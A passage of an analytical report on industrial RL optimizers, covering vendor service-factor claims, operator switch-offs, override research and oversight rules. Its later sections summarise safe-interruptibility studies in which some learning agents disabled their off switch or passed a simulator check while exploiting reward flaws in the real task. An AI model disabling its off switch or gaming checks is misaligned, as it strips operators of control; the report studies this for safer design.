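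At Big West, as at ENEOS Materials, the optimizer replaced manual adjustments rather than a working MPC controller, at least on the debutaniser. Big West had considered conventional advanced process control several times but expected that it would take too much work and that the refinery's limited instruments would hamper it.

### Engagement at the hydrocracker

Imubit's other percentage comes from a plant that already had advanced process control. Its *Hydrocracker Yield Improvement* describes an unnamed refinery's hydrocracker, which uses hydrogen to break heavy oil into lighter products. The existing controls managed the feed and product separation, but people adjusted the reactor temperature targets only daily or weekly. Imubit's controller took over those targets. According to the company, this was worth $8–12 million a year "at 80% engagement", based on two months of operation.

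The 80% could be the share of time the controller was on during those two months, or an assumption Imubit used to turn the result into an annual figure. If it was measured, it falls between the two MPC averages in the Oil & Gas Journal, 77% and 86%. Either way, two months is too short to show a slow decline in use.

If an operator switched Imubit's controller off, the existing controls would keep the hydrocracker running at its last temperature targets. The refinery would lose some profit, but the operator might not notice any difference during the shift. An engagement rate of 80% there would be a better sign of acceptance than the same rate at Yokkaichi, where operators have more manual work when they switch the controller off.

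### Days on and days off

Imubit's *Unlock new value* includes a planning engineer's testimonial that the plant makes more money "on days we run Imubit than days we don't". This implies that the plant has run without Imubit on some days, but it doesn't show how many or why. The engineer adds that the plant now has "24×7 optimized units", so those days may date from an earlier period, perhaps when the controller was new.

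The comparison could also favour the controller even if it had no effect. Suppose a unit earns $100,000 on a steady day and $60,000 on a day with an upset, and operators switch the controller off for every upset. The unit would earn $40,000 more on days with the controller on, but the upsets would account for the whole difference.

Imubit sometimes makes a fairer comparison. Hwang and Mukund (2022) compared periods with the same feed rate at a catalytic cracker and reported a gain of $0.53 per barrel while the optimizer was engaged. Matching the feed rate avoids comparing a busy day with a quiet one, but the feed's quality or the condition of the equipment could still differ. Alternating between the optimizer and the old controls on a fixed schedule, as BCOOLER's developers did, would even out most of these differences.

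According to Buenemann (2024), Imubit's dashboard shows when control was on or off and how the process performed in each state, so the records needed to calculate a service factor exist. Regan Howell, chief operating officer of the refiner Monroe Energy, uses them to show executives what the software is worth. Howell also explains, plausibly, that operators leave control on because they want an uneventful 12-hour shift and the controller makes the routine adjustments for them.

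Other testimonials are about whether operators understand the controller. A control board operator quoted in Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control* reports that the prediction plots "mean that I always understand which moves the unit will make". This is encouraging, because the operator works with the screens and the comment suggests that they show what the controller will do next. But Imubit chose the quotation, and an operator who knows which move is coming may still think the move is wrong.

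Imubit's standard contract bars customers from giving third parties the results of any evaluation for benchmarking or competitive purposes without its written approval, so customers can't freely supply the missing information themselves. A refinery that wanted to contribute its engagement figures to a comparison of suppliers would probably need permission. Imubit may have good commercial reasons for this, but the clause makes it harder to conduct an independent survey like EPRI's of boiler optimizers.

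### Other suppliers

Other companies mainly advertise the benefits of their software. AspenTech's *Aspen DMC3*, a page about MPC software that can include neural networks, promises 2–5% more throughput and 10% less energy use. Honeywell says its advanced process control typically increases production by 1–3%. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token production across your AI factory infrastructure* reports 30% lower cooling costs from AI control in data centres.

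The percentage gains that suppliers report don't show how much of the time their optimizers ran. A gain of 1.8% over a year could come from an optimizer that adds 2% when it is on and is on 90% of the time, or from one that adds 3% and is on 60% of the time. Operators would have switched off or avoided the second optimizer far more often.

AspenTech treats running time as a selling point and offers remote monitoring to "increase controller uptime". *Chevron achieves faster controller recovery after unit turnarounds*, a third-party summary of an AspenTech case study, reports 100% uptime for conventional MPC at Chevron. It also mentions savings for each day a controller would otherwise have been offline after a turnaround, a planned maintenance shutdown. If the 100% leaves out days spent rebuilding models, it measures only how consistently Chevron's controllers ran once they were ready.

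Suppliers also often cite how long an application has been in service. In *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*, Linares and Spinner report that their company, oPRO.ai, has had an application in closed loop for over two years. It combines a neural network with a search for the best moves and adjusts ten manipulated variables on a group of distillation columns. The refinery now runs a second one on a parallel unit. A repeat order is good evidence that the managers were satisfied, but the reported length of service would be the same if operators had switched the first application off every weekend.

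### What remote maintenance could change

Suppliers have a strong argument that their optimizers will last longer than MPC did. Many MPC applications degraded through neglect, which Imubit's service is meant to prevent. Its staff monitor each controller, propose retraining when the plant's operation shifts and do most of the work themselves. At least once a quarter, they check whether a stable model needs retraining. If this works as described, a plant would be less likely to lose its optimizer because one engineer left.

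Imubit also has a financial reason to keep its controllers useful, because it charges an annual subscription that customers may not renew if they stop using the software. The company reports more than seven years of closed-loop use, which may only mean that its first controller started that long ago. If one controller has run for the whole period without a major interruption, it has outlasted most estimates for unmaintained MPC.

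Big West's catalytic cracker shows the value and limits of this service. Imubit's controller first raised the yield of liquid products by 0.6% on average. The improvement slowed after changes to the refinery's crude oil column altered the cracker's feed, so the two companies retrained the model. Retraining after such a change typically requires at least a couple of months of new data and then up to two weeks of work. If a plant left its controller off throughout, it would lose about 74 days, or 1,776 of 8,000 available hours. That would reduce the service factor to 78%, even with prompt maintenance and operators who never distrusted a move. The plant could instead run the outdated controller while it collected data, but its operators would then see more moves that really were wrong.

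Remote staff also can't free a sticking valve or persuade a night crew to restart a controller. Kellie Hickey, an Imubit engineer, writes in PTQ's Q4 2025 issue that someone at the plant still has to champion the system. She adds that applications run more of the time when operators are trained and have a knowledgeable person to contact. Support also depends on the customer continuing to pay, and some owners of boiler optimizers decided not to. Under Imubit's standard contract, the subscription rises by 5% a year, so the sixth year costs about 28% more than the first.

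### Figures to ask for

Buyers are in the best position to ask for better figures before they sign a contract, when they can also negotiate permission to share their own. A regulator could ask for the same figures without naming the plants. Six would be enough to compare an RL optimizer with MPC:

1. **Installations and removals.** How many applications has the supplier ever put into closed loop, and how many have plants removed? The answer should include the date and reason for each removal.
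2. **Service factor over each application's whole life.** The supplier should define available hours and give the lowest and median results as well as the average.
3. **Share of MVs free to move.** Operators can clamp an RL optimizer while its dashboard still shows it as engaged.
4. **Number and length of switch-offs.** The log should distinguish an operator's decision from an automatic shutdown, and show how long each restart took.
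5. **Operators' recorded reasons.** A short list at the moment of switching off, with options such as "upset", "bad instrument" and "move not understood", would provide evidence that the MPC record lacks.
6. **Support hours and retraining per year.** A service factor of 90% that depends on a supplier's engineer checking the controller every day may not survive a cheaper contract.

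## Is switching off a safety check or a failure of adoption?

Switching off can be both a safety check and a failure of adoption. An operator who stops an optimizer from making a harmful move protects the plant, and this can be worthwhile even if most switch-offs are false alarms. Adoption often fails later, when nobody finds the fault behind the switch-off or turns the optimizer back on. Plants don't seem to have published records that show how often each happens. Whether switching off does more good than harm depends on how many surprising moves are harmful, how much harm they do and how long the optimizer stays off.

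### What an operator can prevent

Operators know things an optimizer doesn't measure. A colleague in the field may have just reported a strange noise from a pump, or a contractor may be about to shut a steam line. When the catalytic cracker lost half its combustion air, the temperature loop, which didn't measure the air, added catalyst. The operator knew why that was wrong. Krebsbach and Musliner see this as one of a class of problems. Controllers depend on assumptions they don't check, so operators need to understand the controller as well as the plant to predict when it will do the wrong thing.

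A reinforcement-learning (RL) optimizer has a similar weakness outside the range of its training. Imubit, for instance, removes upsets, start-ups and shutdowns from its training data. When the plant enters one of these states, a neural network still produces a setpoint, and it looks no different from a good one. Switching the optimizer off limits how long the plant follows that setpoint.

Plants rely mainly on trips and interlocks, rather than the off switch, to prevent accidents. These work whether or not an operator notices anything, and ENEOS Materials kept them active at Yokkaichi. An operator who switches off an optimizer mostly prevents smaller losses that can still be expensive, such as a batch of impure product, a damaged pump or an unnecessary shutdown.

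### What a needless switch-off costs

If most surprising moves are correct, most switch-offs needlessly lose some profit. As a rough guide, the middle of Imubit's estimated range for its hydrocracker is a gain of $10 million a year. Spread over 6,400 hours (80% of 8,000), that is about $1,560 an hour, so an operator who switches the controller off for six hours gives up about $9,400. The loss is easy to miss because no alarm sounds and the product still meets its specification.

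Switching off can also hide a fault. *Continuous Data Mining to Sustain Advanced Process Control and Process Capability* (2013), a conference abstract, describes how a plant can lose part of the benefit of advanced control when changes in instruments, basic loops or the process go undiagnosed, or all of it if someone eventually switches the controls off. With the controller off, its odd moves stop, and nobody has an urgent reason to look for the fault that caused them, such as a sticking valve.

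Plants can use the same events to find faults. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* describes distillation columns at a chemical plant in Marl, Germany, that needed manual intervention so often that the operator "couldn't take his eyes off the columns for one minute". The plant measured the interventions, identified their causes and stabilised the process. Yokogawa was promoting its own benchmarking service, and the operators were not switching off an optimizer, but the case shows how a record of takeovers can lead to repairs.

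### Hits and false alarms

A switch-off can be treated as the result of a test for harmful moves. If the operator stops a harmful move, that is a hit. Stopping a harmless move is a false alarm, and leaving a harmful one running is a miss. The share of switch-offs that are justified is:

justified share = *bh* ÷ [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of surprising moves that are harmful. The operator stops a share *h* of the harmful moves and a share *f* of the harmless ones.

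Suppose 1% of surprising moves are harmful, and operators stop 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 surprising moves, 10 are harmful and operators stop 8 of them. They also stop 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 8 of the 107 switch-offs, or about 7%, are justified. These operators have fairly good judgement, since they are eight times as likely to stop a harmful move as a harmless one, but most of their switch-offs are false alarms because harmless moves are 99 times as common.

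With the same operators and 10,000 surprising moves, the result changes sharply with the base rate:

| Share of surprising moves that are harmful | Harmful moves stopped | Harmless moves stopped | Justified share of switch-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |

All of these rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones in a control room. But the table shows why a plant can't judge its operators only by the share of their switch-offs that were justified. That share also depends on how many of the optimizer's moves are harmful. It will rise if the optimizer's model becomes outdated, even if the operators behave as before, and the same operators will look overcautious if the optimizer is well maintained.

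An average can also combine two different situations. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 surprising moves happen while the plant is outside the range of the training data, and 6 of those are harmful, compared with only 4 of the other 970. With the same operators, 67% of switch-offs outside the training range are justified, but only 3% of those inside it are. An out-of-range warning like the one in the Kawasaki optimizers would help operators tell these situations apart.

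### When a low share is worth the cost

Even if only 7% of switch-offs are justified, they may save more than they cost. The harm that each hit must prevent for the plant to break even is:

break-even harm = profit lost per switch-off ÷ justified share

With the hydrocracker's $1,560 an hour and a justified share of 7.5% (8 ÷ 107), the result depends heavily on how long the controller stays off:

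| Time off per switch-off | Profit lost per switch-off | Break-even harm per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $780 | $10,400 |
| 6 hours | $9,400 | $125,000 |
| 58 hours (a weekend) | $90,600 | $1.2 million |

Krebsbach and Musliner write that one mistyped valve position can disrupt a refinery for hours and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a harmful move by an optimizer costs about the same, switching the optimizer off for half an hour is easily worth it, six hours might be, and a whole weekend probably isn't.

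Cutting the time off from six hours to half an hour lowers the break-even harm by a factor of 12. To get the same reduction through better judgement, operators would have to raise the justified share from 7% to 90%. Most plants would probably find it easier to restart their optimizers sooner.

Discouraging switch-offs also lets more harmful moves through. If pressure from managers led operators to stop only 2% of harmless moves and 50% of harmful ones, switch-offs per 1,000 surprising moves would fall from 107 to about 25. The justified share would rise from 7% to 20%, but the number of harmful moves missed would rise from two to five. At six hours each, the 82 avoided switch-offs would save about $770,000. The plant would gain only if the three extra misses cost less than about $256,000 each, though its service factor would improve even if it lost money.

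### Taking over with the least margin

These calculations assume that switching the optimizer off prevents the harm. But Krebsbach and Musliner observed that advanced process control (APC) in refineries holds a unit close to several limits at once, and that operators usually turn it off just when something breaks. The operators therefore take over when the unit has the least margin.

Suppose a distillation column floods when its differential pressure reaches 100 millibars. An operator running the column by hand keeps it at 90, while the optimizer keeps it at 98 to get more feed through. If a fault raises the differential pressure by 1 millibar a minute, the operator running by hand has ten minutes before the column floods, while one taking over from the optimizer has two. Johnsen and Park (2025) write in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that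 it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis.

If late takeovers prevent only half the harm, the break-even figure for a six-hour switch-off doubles to about $250,000. This weakens the case for relying on operators to rescue the plant, but it doesn't mean they should leave the optimizer on. Acting earlier would often be better, for example by moving the column back to 90 before a storm or a change of crude oil. Engineers could also program the optimizer to move away from its limits when a warning appears, before the operator has to take over.

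Manual control has its own risks. An operator who means to open a valve to 9% may type 99, and the distributed control system (DCS) will carry out the command. Even if the operator corrects the mistake immediately, hundreds of pounds of extra material may already have passed through the valve. Krebsbach and Musliner also describe operators who shorten procedures. A written procedure may call for closing a valve gradually over half an hour, but an operator might close it in two large steps a few minutes apart and never realise that this caused the disruption that followed.

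The operator may not find out from anyone else either. A trainer who had recorded such mistakes told the researchers he would not discuss them with the operators involved, because he didn't want to offend or anger them. If nobody attributes these losses to manual operation, people at the plant may blame the original upset, or the optimizer that was running when it began.

### The opposite error

An operator can also trust a controller for too long. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a serious incident at a plant in Nanjing, China, that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. Model predictive control (MPC) was changing the plant's oxygen output, which typically takes an operator 80–100 manual adjustments in 20 minutes. A key measurement read about 2.6% too low, so the controller made the wrong moves.

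Nitrogen began to block the argon columns. The operators didn't recognise that the controller was behaving abnormally and left it on until an indicator of the blockage fell below 97% and set off an alarm. Their manual response was then slow and inefficient, and the indicator fell below 92%, the level at which the plant must stop production immediately. The incident lasted six hours. The plant discharged a large amount of argon, and the poor-quality oxygen seriously affected steel production downstream.

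Switching the controller off earlier would have been correct. The investigators could tell because the plant had recorded the blockage indicator, the faulty measurement, and whether the operator or the controller was in charge. A service factor would have counted the time before the alarm as successful use and the hours of recovery as lost use.

In serious accidents, operators may more often act too late or not at all than too hastily. Yang and colleagues cite an accident inventory in which 40% of human errors were failures to act and 31% were delays. The inventory isn't specific to MPC, and accident records omit needless switch-offs that caused no accident. Still, the figures show why a plant shouldn't treat a low number of switch-offs as a goal in itself.

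The researchers also tested two novice operators on a simulator, where the controller made wrong decisions during three tasks. The shortest delay before either operator took over was 114 seconds, partly because the process is slow and the effects of a wrong decision take time to appear. The controller acts every 30 seconds, so it had time for at least three more moves. The operator trained with the researchers' software took over sooner than the one trained by an experienced colleague. With only one person in each group, the difference could be due to the individuals rather than their training.

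The test measured how quickly the two operators reacted to wrong decisions, but not how often they would have interrupted correct ones. All three tasks contained mistakes, so someone who distrusted every move could have done well. The software's training mode for faults has nine abnormal settings and one normal one, so if each is equally likely, trainees see a faulty controller 90% of the time. This is useful practice at taking over, but trainees might then switch the controller off too readily on a plant where it is usually right. Including more normal runs in training would let instructors measure false alarms too.

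### Whether overrides improve results

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether plant operators improve results overall when they switch off advanced process control. Studies of other automated systems suggest that overrides help when people have useful information that the system lacks, but that unrestricted overrides can make results worse.

The nearest comparison to closed-loop control comes from robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people could intervene while supervising robots that had to cover an area, and the researchers simulated what would happen after each intervention. People generally improved on the robot's performance in three of four scenarios but did worse than the robot in the fourth. Experienced and intermediate operators did better than the robot alone, while novices made no significant difference. If the same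 is true of plants, switch-offs by an inexperienced night crew might improve results less than those by a crew that knows the unit well.

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on overrides at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 vending machines, where AI decided how to restock the machines. The researchers assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two reductions per machine.

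| Rule | Change in inventory | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm to sales |

When the number of overrides was limited, workers chose better products to override, and experienced workers were among those who gained most. The workers evidently had useful knowledge, but they used it more selectively under the limit.

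A plant can't safely copy this by allowing each operator two switch-offs a week, because a third might be necessary. It could instead restrict how many limits a crew may keep clamped at once, while leaving the off switch unrestricted. Crews would then have to choose which clamps they needed.

Child-welfare screeners make a different kind of decision, but they also showed some ability to spot errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a tool that estimates risk to help staff decide which calls to a child-maltreatment hotline to follow up. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when it had displayed a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In the terms of the calculation above, their hit rate was higher than their false-alarm rate, but that alone doesn't show that most of their overrides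 were right.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews a wider body of research and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Most of the evidence suggests that letting people override an algorithm does not improve outcomes. Explanations don't help either, and may make it harder for people to identify mistakes. These findings cast serious doubt on the assumption that an off switch and a good display will make an optimizer safe.

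Plant operators probably have an advantage over government officials in judging when to override an algorithm. An official may wait years to learn whether a prediction about a person was right, or never find out, while an operator usually sees the effect of a move within minutes or hours and can check it against other instruments. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) helps explain the mixed results. Human adjustments can improve accuracy when an algorithm is deficient or a person has important knowledge that it lacks. By that standard, an operator who switches off an optimizer because a pump is vibrating has a much better case than one who does so only because a move looks odd.

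### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems. Johnsen and Park summarise its aim as ensuring that people can monitor these systems and intervene to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article requires designs that let people disregard or override the system's output, bring it to a safe stop, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It therefore addresses both the needless move that an operator should stop and the misplaced trust seen in Nanjing.

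Many plant optimizers may fall outside these rules. Counting as a safety component is one of the main ways an industrial system becomes high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes AI used solely for performance optimization unrelated to safety from that category, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A company therefore has a stronger argument for exemption if its optimizer sits beneath independent trips and interlocks than if the optimizer could cause a dangerous release by itself.

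Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes critical infrastructure, and the rules for Annex III uses had been due to apply from 2 August 2026.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published more specific advice in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in systems that control physical equipment, and following it is voluntary. The agencies recommend that:

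- every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- companies set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI control;
- contracts with suppliers specify when AI features can be disabled, with the operator in control of this;
- emergency procedures explain how to bypass or replace the AI system.

"Operator" in the guidance can mean the company that runs the plant, so a contract that follows the guidance should also state what the person in the control room may do.

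CISA also advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. If a person had to approve every move, closed-loop control would become advisory mode, which Google's data-centre operators found too laborious. The guidance offers a more practical option for some systems: requiring human intervention only when the system crosses a safety threshold or the plant changes state.

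The agencies also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Operators who almost never switch off an optimizer get little practice at taking over, so a plant with a service factor of 99% may need more simulator training than one where takeovers are routine.

### What a log must record

Plants already store much of the necessary data. Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues explain in *Workflow mining of operator audit trails* that a plant's historian, the database of its operating history, usually records every manual intervention, but that companies typically don't analyse these records further. The medium-sized power plant they studied stored 8,000 signals and about 80 million events a year. To find the cause of an intervention, the researchers compared the signals just before it with their normal values.

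This method can reconstruct the plant's state, but it can't show what the operator was thinking. A log that separates a useful safety check from a failure of adoption needs four things: the reason for the switch-off, the state of the plant, the outcome and the time to restart. Three invented entries show how they work together:

| Reason given | Plant state | Outcome | Time to restart | Assessment |
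|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed cut not understood | Steady, no alarms | A later check found that the cut was correct | 4 hours, at the shift change | False alarm |
| Pump vibrating | High flow, no alarms | A technician found a worn bearing | 3 hours | Justified; engineers should add a flow limit |
| Analyser failed | Reading frozen | A technician repaired the analyser in 2 hours | 58 hours | Justified switch-off, but a failure to restart |

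Even when operators pick from a short list of reasons, they may log "upset" instead of "move not understood" if they expect criticism, which would hide the problem the log is meant to measure. Johnsen and Park point to the "just culture" rule in European aviation law, under which staff aren't punished for decisions that match their training and experience, except in cases of gross negligence. A plant could adopt the same rule for switch-offs.

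The software can save the plant's state automatically. This record should include the optimizer's latest moves and forecasts, active limits, alarms, failed instruments, and whether the plant was outside the range of the training data. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps, and identifying the AI separately from human users. Those logs would show who made each change, but the operator would still have to give the reason for a takeover.

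The outcome is the hardest part to establish, because once the operator has taken over, nobody can observe what the optimizer would have done to the plant. Engineers can let it keep calculating in the background and test its moves on a simulator, much as the robot researchers did with human interventions. But the simulator used to train the optimizer may contain the same mistake that led to the bad move. Repair reports and laboratory samples provide a separate check. When the evidence is unclear, engineers should record the outcome as unknown rather than assume that the operator was wrong.

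To measure the time to restart, the log should record when the original problem ended and when the optimizer came back on. Someone has to review these times soon enough to act on them. Forbes and colleagues suggest that operations staff review service factors daily or weekly, and that managers review use and financial results every three to six months. Even a weekly review could find a missed restart only after the plant had lost much of the profit.

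A list of switch-offs leaves out the misses, when an operator should have intervened but didn't. To find them, engineers also need to review alarms, impure product and equipment damage that occurred while the optimizer was on, and judge each case. To estimate the false-alarm rate, they need to count the surprising moves that operators left alone, perhaps by flagging every move larger than 95% of the previous year's.

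If a unit has 50 switch-offs a year and 7% of them are justified, it would record only three or four justified switch-offs annually, so a reliable answer from one unit may take years. Companies could learn faster by combining logs from several units, as long as they used the same definitions and kept steady periods separate from upsets.

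## What does being switched off do to an optimizer that keeps learning?

If an optimizer retrains on data from the plant, operators influence what it learns each time they switch it off. It can learn to avoid the moves that make operators intervene, whether or not those moves are harmful. Model predictive control (MPC) with a fixed model doesn't have this problem, because switching it off doesn't change its model or objective. Most of the reinforcement-learning (RL) optimizers now in plants also seem to run a fixed policy until engineers replace it. The effect therefore matters mainly for the few that keep learning, which are in building cooling and water treatment.

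### How a switch-off changes the training data

An optimizer gets no experience of its own moves while it is off. If operators switch it off in every storm, it will have learned no more about storms after five years than it had at the start, and they will have good reason to keep switching it off. The plant still records what the operators do by hand, but those records may not be enough for the optimizer to learn from. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of a working drinking-water plant, notes that operators' data cover too few different actions. BCOOLER's engineers left out data collected under the old control rules for much the same reason.

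If building staff had switched BCOOLER off for six hours every hot afternoon, it would have lost a quarter of its new data, including all of its new data on hot afternoons. The predictions of its ten networks would probably have differed more for those conditions. Because BCOOLER normally penalizes actions with uncertain predictions, it would then have become more conservative on any hot afternoon when staff left it on.

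A takeover can also end the optimizer's record before an action's reward arrives. Suppose an optimizer spends 5 heating a storage tank at two in the afternoon so that it can save 12 when electricity is expensive at six. If an operator takes over at four and the record ends there, heating the tank looks like a loss of 5 instead of a gain of 7. After enough takeovers like this, the optimizer will stop storing heat.

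Engineers could also reward uptime, for example by adding a bonus for every hour the optimizer stays on. The optimizer would then also lose the bonus when one of its moves led operators to switch it off. Engineers could produce the same effect without changing the reward by trying several versions of a policy and keeping the one with the best service factor.

### A bold setting and a cautious one

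Suppose an optimizer can run a unit at either of two settings for an eight-hour shift. The bold setting saves 10 an hour compared with the fallback, but in half of the shifts operators switch the optimizer off after one hour and leave it off. The cautious setting saves 6 an hour, and operators never interrupt it. The average savings per shift are:

bold = ½ × (8 × 10) + ½ × (1 × 10) = 45

cautious = 8 × 6 = 48

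An optimizer that learns from these totals will settle on the cautious setting, although the bold one would save 80 if nobody interrupted it.

This may be a good result. The operators may know that the bold setting makes a pump vibrate, in which case the optimizer has learned their preference without anyone writing it into the reward. But the setting may be harmless and merely look odd on the screen, and then the optimizer has only learned to avoid whatever alarms the operators.

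We can't tell from the recorded savings whether the operators prevented any harm. Suppose the bold setting would have caused $100 of pump damage in every interrupted shift. Without the operators, it would have saved an average of $80 less $50 in damage, or $30 a shift, so the cautious setting is better. If it would have caused no damage, it would have averaged $80, and caution costs the plant $32 a shift. In both cases, the optimizer's data show averages of $45 for the bold setting and $48 for the cautious one, so someone has to investigate the interrupted shifts to find out which case is true.

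The service factor would rise from 56% with the bold setting to 100% with the cautious one. Managers might take this as growing acceptance, but a harmless setting would have much the same effect as clamping, even though no operator had narrowed a limit.

What the optimizer learns also depends on how long it stays off:

bold = 80 − 10 × share of shifts interrupted × hours off per interruption

If operators still interrupted half of the shifts but restarted the optimizer after 30 minutes, the bold setting would average 77.5, well above the cautious one. At that interruption rate, the cautious setting has the higher average only if the optimizer stays off for more than 6.4 hours each time. Quick restarts therefore help keep the optimizer from abandoning a harmless setting, but they also give it less reason to abandon a harmful one.

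### Learning rules that disregard interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked how to keep interruptions from distorting what an RL system learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff have to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to prioritize the boxes outside.

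They compared two standard learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + *γ* × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

As before, *γ* gives later rewards less weight. With *γ* very close to 1, Q-learning would value the bold setting at about 80, because after the first hour it adds the 70 that the best continuation would save, even if an operator has just taken over. Sarsa adds 70 in half of the shifts and nothing in the other half, so it values the setting at about 45.

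In the long run, Q-learning therefore learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, while Sarsa learns to allow for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that a small change makes Sarsa behave like Q-learning in this respect. Their "Safe Sarsa" learns from the next action its own policy would have chosen, instead of the one that followed the interruption. They left open whether policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, can easily be changed in the same way. Lademann and colleagues trained the ETA factory's policy with a policy-search method.

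The result holds only if the software records a takeover as a temporary change in the optimizer's own policy. If it records the takeover as an event in the plant, like a power cut that ends the savings, Q-learning will also value the bold setting at 45.

The proof for these two rules also depends on assumptions that a real plant doesn't meet. The number of situations must be finite, the system must be able to get from any situation to any other, and the optimizer must keep trying every action in every situation forever. A refinery has continuous measurements, its equipment wears out, and nobody would let an optimizer try every action.

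An off switch that always worked could prevent some of this exploration. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the system ignore some interruptions while it learns, less and less often over time. In one of their schedules, the chance of ignoring an interruption at a given step is:

*c* ÷ ln *t*

Here *t* is the number of steps so far, and *c* is a constant no greater than 1. With *c* = 1 and a decision every five minutes, the off switch would still fail about 9% of the time after a year, though it would be tried again five minutes later. A smaller *c* would make failures rarer but give the optimizer less of the experience it is missing. Few plants would accept such a switch, so engineers would have to get that experience from a simulator or a supervised test.

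Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. In a plant, operators often intervene because the reward or the limits left something out, such as the vibrating pump. An optimizer that learned nothing from their interruptions would keep choosing the bold setting, and operators would have to stop it every time.

### What else an optimizer may disregard

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. They tested several learning rules in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so made many of its later moves random.

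| Learning rule | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action its policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which keep the policies with the highest total reward | Yes | No |

The rules that ignored the supervisor also ignored the harm from the whisky, because the supervisor and the whisky both interfere with the agent's actions. A sticking valve in a plant also interferes, by making a different move from the one the optimizer requested. Engineers would want the optimizer to learn about the valve but perhaps not about the operator. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes arrange this by choosing which interventions to treat as changes to the action and which as part of the environment.

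Another of their tests is relevant to plants that check policies in a simulator. A supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward there. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. The agent could tell the two settings apart, which a plant optimizer may not be able to do. Still, if engineers reward a policy for passing a check, they may get one that passes without behaving well in the plant.

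In a plant with several learning agents, an operator who stops one agent also changes the conditions in which the others learn. This would apply to the coordinated agents at Fadhili if they kept learning. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory of safe interruptibility to agents that people can interrupt independently.

### Which deployed optimizers keep learning

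*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed RL systems should keep learning, acknowledges that they typically stop. The optimizers in plants mostly fit that description:

| System | Learning after start-up | Could switch-offs affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER | Daily retraining during the live tests | Yes, mainly through missing data |
| RLTune (water treatment) | Continuous, according to its supplier | Probably; the supplier has not explained how it scores takeovers |
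| Imubit | Engineers retrain the controller when the plant's operation shifts | Only through the data they choose |
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | A new version after the 2022 test; no report of automatic retraining | Only through the data used for new versions |
| ETA Research Factory | None; Lademann and colleagues list online learning as future work | No |

BCOOLER would probably not have learned caution the way the example describes. Luo and colleagues trained it on average power over the 15 minutes after each decision, not on total savings per shift. It made a decision every five minutes, so a takeover could affect the results of at most the last three decisions before it. In an hour at the bold setting, at least nine of the 12 decisions would therefore show the full saving. The short horizon also prevents BCOOLER from learning from benefits that arrive hours later.

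RLTune is the clearest commercial example of an optimizer that keeps learning. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, it starts with a year or two of a utility's records and then adapts continuously to live data. Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports that RL Core's technology is active in three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia. At one site, Drayton Valley, the system adjusts chemical doses throughout the day. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports that results there indicate a 13% reduction in chemical use.

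RLCore's co-founder Martha White told WaterWorld that the software doesn't learn directly from operators' decisions when they take over. It therefore doesn't copy them, but takeovers could still leave gaps in its data or cut its rewards short. Her co-founder Ganesh Rao gave the example of an operator who knows that a football game will raise the load, which is information the software lacks. If the operator takes over for the game and the software treats the takeover as a penalty for its current settings, it will learn to avoid those settings on ordinary days too.

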